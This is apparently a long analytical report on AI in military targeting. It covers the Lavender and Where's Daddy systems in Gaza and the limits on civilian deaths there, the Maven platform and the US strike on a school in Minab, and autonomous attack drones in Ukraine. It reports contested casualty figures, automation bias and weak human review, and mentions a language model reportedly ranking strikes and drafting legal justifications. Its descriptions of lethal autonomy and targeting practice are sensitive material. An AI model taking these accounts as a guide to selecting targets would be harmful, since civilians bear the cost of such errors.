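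Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision. The sources did not say how long officers spent reviewing the alerts themselves. Abraham reports that on several occasions the bomb hit a house after the targeted man had left, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was still there.

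The IDF's explanation of its data tools does not mention Where's Daddy. The IDF replies in general terms that Hamas places fighters and weapons among civilians, and that commanders assess each strike individually. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an unnamed Israeli military source added that new information often leads commanders to reconsider a strike they have already approved. Abraham's sources agreed that Hamas ran tunnels under hospitals and schools and kept military equipment near civilian buildings. But they said the army had routinely chosen to bomb suspected militants in homes where no military activity was taking place.

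### Permitted civilian deaths

Each target file showed how many civilians an attack was likely to kill. According to one of +972's sources, a general directive set the limit. Under "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file showed five or fewer likely civilian deaths. Raising the limit immediately made more targets available to strike, without any new intelligence about them.

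Officers gave Abraham different figures for how many civilians they could kill with each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. One said up to 20, and another said up to 15. B. said that the limit began at 15, dropped to five after a week and later rose again, and that the limit of five made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was home. In earlier wars the army had allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. Two sources said that the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials. According to Diario TI, it found that the limit for planned strikes rose from zero to 20 on 7 October and fell to 10 on 5 November, and that by late January nearly all such strikes needed special approval. The two separate investigations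 differ somewhat on dates and numbers, but both found that the army had a standing limit and had raised it sharply.

The IDF replies that these figures misdescribe its procedure. It says its thresholds determined when a more senior commander had to approve a strike, and that this commander could refuse. In October 2026 it said the real thresholds were "much lower" than the film *NAZA* claimed, but did not give them, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026). An officer whom Abraham calls A. contradicts the IDF, saying that up to 20 civilian deaths needed no special permission. The approval records for a sample of strikes would show who is right, but the IDF has not published them.

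Even a low limit on civilian deaths doesn't account for the military advantage that a proportionality judgment must weigh. It would allow as many civilian deaths to kill a man who guards a warehouse as to kill a man about to launch a rocket. Lavender's score doesn't measure that advantage either, since it only estimates how likely someone is to be a militant. One source was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill a foot soldier.

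The estimates of civilian harm were also unreliable. One source told +972 that the army knew exactly how many civilians would die in every home, but B. said officers often couldn't tell whether people were home. Abraham reports that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza, including one that estimates how many civilians are in an area, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

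A limit on the civilian deaths expected from each strike does not limit the total. If an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill four civilians, each strike is within a limit of five, and no officer has to approve the expected total of 4,000 deaths. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that strike-by-strike approval made mass killing look like thousands of lawful decisions.

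Multiplying 100 junior targets by 15 permitted deaths gives 1,500, the most deaths the limit would allow. Rehak calls this figure a likely minimum, but the limit does not predict how many people will die. By 11 November 2023 the UN had counted 11,078 Palestinians killed, or about 0.7 for each target the IDF said it had attacked. That average covers both crowded homes and empty launch sites, and it omits bodies still under the rubble.

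Defenders of the IDF also point out that the law requires armies to estimate civilian harm. Sarit Zehavi, a reserve officer who helped to develop the Israeli procedure, said it was meant to reduce casualties by prompting commanders to take precautions, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*. An estimate protects civilians when it leads commanders to take precautions, but much less when they use it only to check that a file falls below the limit.

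### Software errors and commanders' choices

Wrong labels came from Lavender and the data people had fed it. Commanders made the other choices that Abraham's sources described. They declared every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, lowered the threshold for marking someone as a target when targets ran short, and struck people at home. To save expensive bombs, they used unguided ones on junior suspects, which usually destroyed the whole house.

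A rough calculation shows how much these choices mattered. A. gave the hypothetical case of one militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose 100 such strikes kill everyone in each house, and 10 per cent of the targets are misidentified. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. The ten strikes on misidentified men kill 110 of those civilians, including the men themselves. The other 900 die beside men whom the software identified correctly, so a perfect classifier would not save them. Striking the same 100 men when they were alone would save the 1,000 other people in the houses.

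But the software also made such a policy easier to carry out. Before the war, officers spent a long time establishing that a senior commander was a legitimate target and finding out when he would be home. They could do this for a few dozen people, but not for tens of thousands. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The IDF, however, told the Washington Post that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced collateral damage.

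It is harder to say whether fewer people would have died without the software. Ben Daniel thinks it made killing on this scale possible, and cites an exchange two days into the war, reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. But Netanyahu then said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down, which suggests he might have pressed for heavy bombing even without the software. In the first five days, half the targets were what the army called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. The army had bombed such towers in earlier wars. It also approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. The Belgian research institute GRIP (2025) writes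 that the destruction might have been the same without AI, and that nobody can know.

### Later testimony, suppliers and courts

In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice. Its directors, Rachel Szor and Abraham, interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them from intelligence. According to the film, the army approved one strike that it expected to kill about 500 civilians. The IDF says it never planned or approved a strike with an expected toll anywhere near that number.

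The IDF also argues that the interviewees saw only the early intelligence work. The military source quoted by JNS listed the later stages as planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a further assessment if new information arrives. An analyst might not know if a lawyer later stopped a strike. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorisation. According to *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), Netanyahu has ordered the investigation and prosecution of the soldiers who took part, which may make further testimony harder to get. The Guardian plans to release the film free online on 7 December.

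American companies supplied some of the computing. In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, head of the army's computing centre, said the army was using Amazon's cloud service and AI tools from Microsoft and Google, according to Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data for its incursion* (2024). In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The following month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. This showed that a supplier could withdraw services during a war, though the army had other suppliers.

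Official findings concern the war as a whole. The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Netanyahu in November 2024 over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies. Neither body has established how accurate Lavender was or how long officers spent on each target. RUSI noted in 2024 that outsiders cannot fully check claims about the systems without access to them.

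The IDF says its assessments of strikes have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, according to Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* (Owen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Israeli courts had convicted two soldiers of harming Palestinians since the war began. On 24 November a committee of the Israeli parliament advanced a bill for an inquiry into 7 October. The bill's explanatory notes raised the possibility of examining whether military conduct in Gaza complied with international law. After Netanyahu's party objected, the bill's sponsor said the inquiry would not investigate soldiers, according to La Notizia's *Indagare sulla condotta militare a Gaza, la proposta accende lo scontro*.

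## The Maven system and the strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and a US intelligence database still listed it as a military site. American planners had loaded that listing into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. People had created the listing years earlier, whereas much of the dispute over Gaza concerns labels that software produced. The dispute over Minab is about why nobody corrected the listing and whether reliance on Maven made a correction less likely.

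The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The fullest account of the inquiry is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), written by Bloomberg reporters and published in the Los Angeles Times. They spoke to officials directly involved, who asked for anonymity and said they could share only some of what they knew.

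### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for militant hideouts with computer vision. Palantir has since turned it into a much broader platform. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the company won a five-year contract in May 2024 to extend Maven to thousands of users at five of the Pentagon's combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. According to Military Times, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo in March 2026 that made Maven an official programme of record and pushed all the services to adopt it by September.

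Maven's data-fusion software combines more than 150 inputs, including satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications, into one picture of the battlefield. Computer vision models label objects in the images. Planning tools find the friendly unit best placed to strike and propose a route and a munition. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said that commanders previously needed eight or nine systems for this work. They can now use one system to go from identifying a target to ordering an attack. After a strike, Maven can process the damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes.

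Anthropic's large language model, Claude, became part of Maven in late 2024. Accounts of what it does there differ. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a person familiar with Claude's military use said it mainly sifts and summarises intelligence reports, while people run the targeting. Military Times writes that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. Some reporters may be crediting Claude with the work of the whole platform. Washington Post sources, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), said it was Maven that suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Anthropic's terms require people to decide on targets. A separate dispute over the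 company's limits on military use had reached the courts by March.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven's image recognition come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are two years older than the Iran war, so they are a poor guide to the models that US forces used there. They also measure a different task from the one that mattered in Minab. Even if a model labelled every object in a photograph of the school correctly, planners could still attack the school if nobody compared the photograph with the database.

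A model's stated confidence can also mislead its users. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting model that was correct roughly 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021 but showed 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

### The opening of the campaign

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 8 April, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air defence sites. The number of strikes may be higher, because forces often hit a target more than once. Israel, for example, had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March.

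The American total averages about 342 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's pace. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News in March that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. His description therefore fits the opening days better than the later weeks.

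Planners wanted to move fast enough to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that the faster pace had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Missile launchers destroyed early can't be used against bases or cities. That benefit may be large, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of it came from Maven. The school was one of 13,000 targets, but this doesn't give an error rate because the Pentagon has not released a count of its mistaken strikes.

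### How the school stayed on the target list

The building originally belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. A fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that the nearby watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, and its walls were painted blue and pink. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and social media accounts, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

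The US record of the site did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Old entries were already a known problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

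In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed, but recorded the change in a system that was not connected to the target database. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, people reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. Officials in the Pentagon inquiry were still examining why.

According to the New York Times, as retold in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling because imagery that old would date from about 2019, when commercial pictures already showed the painted walls and the pitch. The officials may have had a poorer picture, or may have looked at a good one without expecting to see a school.

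In late February, shortly after diplomatic talks collapsed, the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening attack. Staff had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Someone loaded the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials said that preparing such lists took staff hours in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

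The site then went through the usual reviews, and confidence that it was a military facility remained high at each stage. It is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting, the optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports a more serious allegation from CNN's anonymous sources. They said that, for the sake of "expediency", senior commanders had ignored warnings that intelligence on potential targets was out of date, and that this led directly to the strike. If the sources are right, the commanders knew they were taking a risk, and the lost 2019 note explains only part of what happened.

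Another group of reviewers, the Biden administration's teams for reducing civilian harm, never saw the site. The administration set up the teams after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, and hired about 166 people for the work. They mapped where civilians lived and gathered, and looked for less dangerous ways to strike. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

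No member of that team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine, though no rule required them. It is uncertain whether a review would have raised questions about this site. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year, but they were speaking about US operations in general. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. The study also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians, which is evidence against the view that protecting civilians makes fighting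 less effective.

About an hour after the war began, teachers in Minab started telephoning parents to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak, a municipal worker, was waiting at the front door for his sons, aged seven and eight, when the first missile hit. Both boys died. He told the Washington Post his story in the presence of a local media organisation with ties to the government.

Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *UN Finds 'Reasonable Grounds' for US War Crimes in Iran*, from Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Iran's ally Hezbollah, reports that a UN fact-finding mission confirmed 157 deaths, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports at least 178 deaths from two strikes, 22 of them in another town, which leaves at least 156 in Minab.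 The mission's chair had put the toll at more than 168 in March, according to UN News (2026). Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths soon after the strike. Egypt Independent, carrying a CNN report, says state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, whereas Gulf News says state media gave 168 as the total killed.

### Reviewers who share a record

A wrong listing can pass several checks. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the mistaken targets they review. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same mistake 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), so eight of every 1,000 mistaken targets would get through.

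Now suppose that all three read the same file. In 80 per cent of the mistaken cases, the file contains a clue that every reviewer notices, such as two dates that don't match. In the other 20 per cent, the file is wrong but consistent, so no reviewer notices the mistake. Each reviewer still misses 20 per cent, but they all miss the same cases, so 200 of the 1,000 mistakes get through. A fourth reviewer who read the same file would catch none of them. If the fourth reviewer looked at a new satellite photograph instead, and missed 20 per cent of the 200, the number would fall to 40.

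Real reviewers fall between these extremes. A lawyer and an imagery specialist ask different questions, but both start from the classification in the file. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had the same difficulty, because their check for a friendly reply relied on a signal the software had already used.

The time available for each target also matters. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the first day's list, so the following figures are only illustrative. One team working around the clock for three days has 4,320 minutes, or about 4.3 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Ten teams splitting the list would have about 43 minutes per target, enough to find and study a recent image. But if a single commander must approve every target and spends ten hours a day on it over the same three days, each target gets 1.8 minutes, and the commander has to trust the teams' conclusions.

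Even so, the rush is a weak excuse for using old imagery. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a site's old photograph with a new one, 14 analysts could make 1,000 comparisons in one 12-hour shift. The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, and it chose when to attack. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under Biden, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as haste in active combat.

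### What part Maven played

Within weeks of the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said AI was not to blame. They blamed the people who had compiled target lists over many years and had missed the changes at the site. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A former senior defense official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the facility had not already been on a target list.

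The officials in the Pentagon inquiry gave a less favourable account in September. They agreed that the intelligence was old, but said that some Central Command personnel had also relied too much on the AI in Maven. Both accounts can be true, because some people can introduce an error and others can miss it because they trust the software too much. The later account probably deserves more weight on this point, because investigators had by then interviewed service members involved in the strike. The reporters did not name their sources for either account.

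Whether Maven itself recommended the school is still unclear. The Los Angeles Times writes that the site went into Maven and later appeared among the recommended targets, but doesn't specify whether software or officers put it there. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Since the site was already in the target database, Maven is unlikely to have discovered it. Maven could have ranked the site highly, or only displayed it to officers who had already decided to hit the Guard's navy. Its records from the last days of February would probably show which it did. CBS News could not establish whether Claude played any part.

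Palantir's spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. But some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. An officer who expected this would take the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or the system had checked the intelligence. This is an error of omission, a kind of automation bias that the aircraft-identification experiments with the public and West Point cadets did not test. Even if Palantir is right about its contract, the misunderstanding may have contributed to the deaths. If it did, the Pentagon's training for Maven users is also at issue.

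Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the military had neglected targeting as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, also blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, but she adds that AI lets bad data cause harm faster and on a larger scale than before. A smaller staff working by hand might have trusted the same listing for the Minab site, but it would have struggled to prepare 1,000 targets in a few days, and might have left out a minor site or reached it later.

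### Whether AI could have caught the error

Albergotti clears AI of blame and also argues that it would probably have avoided this mistake. A program could have looked up each set of coordinates on a public map, searched for the names of nearby institutions and compared new satellite images with old ones. The school had its own website and a painted playground, so even a simple search might have identified it.

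The military already had software that could compare satellite images in fine detail, but according to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers would send a target to it only if they had noticed an anomaly. This arrangement is least useful when an old record looks normal. Running the comparison on every target would have removed the need for a reviewer to suspect a problem first.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new tools that re-examine the intelligence on a target, look for anything that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it comes from one anonymous source, who gave no figures for anomalies or false alarms. A fair test would run the tools on old target files, including the Minab file as it stood in February,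 and count how many known mistakes they found.

The value of such tools would depend largely on how often they raise false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 targets include ten civilian sites, and that a tool finds eight of them but also flags 10 per cent of the 990 military sites. Analysts would receive 107 warnings, 99 of them false. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take about 27 hours, which is worthwhile to find eight civilian sites. But analysts who see about 12 false alarms for every correct warning may begin to dismiss warnings quickly, especially when commanders want the list by morning. The tool would also miss two civilian sites, and officers might be more confident than before that these were military targets.

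The tools also need sources beyond the target database, or they will repeat its errors as the three reviewers did. Public sources can be wrong too, since a map may be out of date and an enemy could register a barracks as a clinic. When sources conflict, it is therefore better for software to send the target back to an analyst than to clear or reject it alone. Some of the fixes don't involve AI. The analyst's note was correct in 2019, and a link between two databases might have brought it to the people choosing targets.

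### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

On 17 September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as a civilian object and saw no evidence of military use. It also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray shot at the base next door. In the mission's view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly, which is more serious than negligence.

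The finding rests on the duty to take feasible precautions, which include verifying a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The public satellite images strongly support this, since verification would have taken little effort. The finding of recklessness depends more on what particular commanders knew, and the best evidence of that is in the Pentagon's files. The mission's report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed the work of the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

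According to the mission's report, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This detail fits poorly with the other accounts. In March, one of the Washington Post's sources said planners had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. An old listing of the site as a Guard facility could explain all of these descriptions, but planners might also have had a separate, more recent reason to strike.

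In March President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the Tomahawks, although it has none. In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Officials in the inquiry said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

Central Command ordered a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside the command, who submitted findings in April. A Pentagon official told CNN that the delay since then came from the need to trace mistakes going back years. CNN also reported that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed review that the DIA usually does after a notable strike. One source said this was because the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. CNN further reported that Central Command had "locked down" the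 interviews, even though commanders still attacking Iran could have learned from them.

In October, people familiar with the plans said the Pentagon intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. It had not disclosed who approved the school as a target, whether anyone ordered vetting, what Maven showed the reviewers or why the database entry went uncorrected. More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March whether the military used Maven to identify the school, but the Pentagon had declined to answer publicly while the inquiry was open.

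Congress has taken up both the strike and the wider use of AI in targeting. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The House's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft would also require the release of the report and of other investigations into civilian harm. In October, negotiators were still working on a common text.

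## Drones in Ukraine that complete an attack without an operator

The missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to a building that people had chosen from a list. In Ukraine, pilots still choose most targets from a drone's live video. But software increasingly flies the last part of the attack, and a few drones search for targets themselves.

The most common attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, more than 1.5 million of them FPVs, according to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported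 in September 2026 that drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties.

### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian forces use portable jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings block the signal when a drone flies low, and delays of two to three seconds make a moving vehicle hard to hit.

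A drone is most likely to lose contact just before impact, when it is low and close to the jammer. By then the pilot has usually found the target, so software that can follow one object for a few hundred metres solves much of the problem without having to recognise an enemy or plan a route.

Engineers have also built drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but adds weight and can snag. A pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that he expected to see more of these drones. His unit had tried AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech" that performed poorly against vehicles on rough ground.

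Russia faces similar pressure because Ukrainian jammers disrupt satellite navigation. Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is why Russia's V2U attack drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

### The last stretch of flight

CSIS describes an attack with VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems. The pilot flies the drone towards the front while watching the video and a reading of signal quality. If jamming begins, the pilot can switch to a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. Near the target area, the pilot looks for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock. The onboard system then steers the drone into the target. The pilot can still adjust the drone's aim while the link lasts,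 for example towards thinner armour, but the attack continues if the link drops.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a similar module for about $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. Such software can follow a tractor or an ambulance as readily as a tank, so the pilot has to make sure it is locked onto a lawful target.

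The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) recounts an attack near the occupied village of Borysivka. Jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from reaching warehouses where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. For the third attempt, a pilot called Lipa used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa and his navigator checked the picture against a map, agreed on the building and locked the drone onto it. The Bumblebee lost its link to the pilot during the dive but kept correcting its course until it hit an outside wall. Another drone filmed the explosion, though it was unclear whether any soldiers had been hurt.

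Links also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a longer-range drone from the same venture, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. An analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment said in an interview that steep dives and sharp turns sometimes break that connection, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*.

A longer lock range can leave the pilot without control for longer. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics increased the range of its lock from 400 metres to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72 seconds. If it loses contact at the start of a 2,000-metre run, the pilot has no control for long enough that someone could walk 100 metres and reach the target.

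### Drones that search for their own targets

A drone that can lock onto a target becomes an autonomous weapon system only when software, rather than a pilot, selects the target. This can be a small step, because the onboard computer that runs the lock can also run a program that recognises trucks or fuel tanks and selects one for the lock to follow.

In mid-2025, drones that could complete an attack without an operator still generally needed one to identify the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Late that year, The New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission, although one Ukrainian company had trained software to find and hit a stationary object such as an oil tank.

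Ukraine had already gone further in at least one test, which New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made public in June. Around mid-2024, ten quadcopters flew to an area near Chasiv Yar with orders to attack whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone maker who disclosed the test. He said there was no video and no connection to the drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the testers concluded that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. This account comes from Kokhanovskyy alone, and without video nobody could check whether the soldiers were legally protected because they were wounded or trying to surrender.

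Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. It is unclear how those tests fitted the rules.

The Hornet is harder to classify because sources differ on who chooses its targets. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine used that many against targets inside Russia in the three months to September 2026, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, says Ukraine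 can launch hundreds towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. The regiment's analyst, however, described the Hornet as a drone with a target lock, and said people largely choose the targets in the force. Operators may well use it both ways. If they often let the software choose targets, Ukraine is already using autonomous weapons on a large scale.

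Russia has used the V2U drone in combat since February 2025. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) records attacks on groups of people, including at markets, but it is weak evidence because it is a machine-written summary of press reports. The evidence is better for an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

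Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russian operators had sent the Molniya drone towards a petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Investigators found that the drones had no antennas but carried small Nvidia computers. The computers were unencrypted, so the investigators could read the code that set out what to attack. This analysis comes from one side in the war, though reporters photographed the computers in two recovered drones and Nvidia confirmed the model. Bondar told Kramer that the three deaths would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type.

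The drone did not reach the tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The victims died because people had sent a weapon to a petrol station in a city, with no link through which anyone could steer it round the building or call it off, and not because software mistook them for soldiers.

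### How often the drones hit

The published hit rates are estimates by officials, soldiers and manufacturers. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting 30 to 50 per cent of their targets, and new pilots as few as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. CSIS later reported that autonomous navigation had raised the rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on those figures, but some of the companies sell the technology, and the interviewees' agreement is weaker evidence than a count of actual hits.

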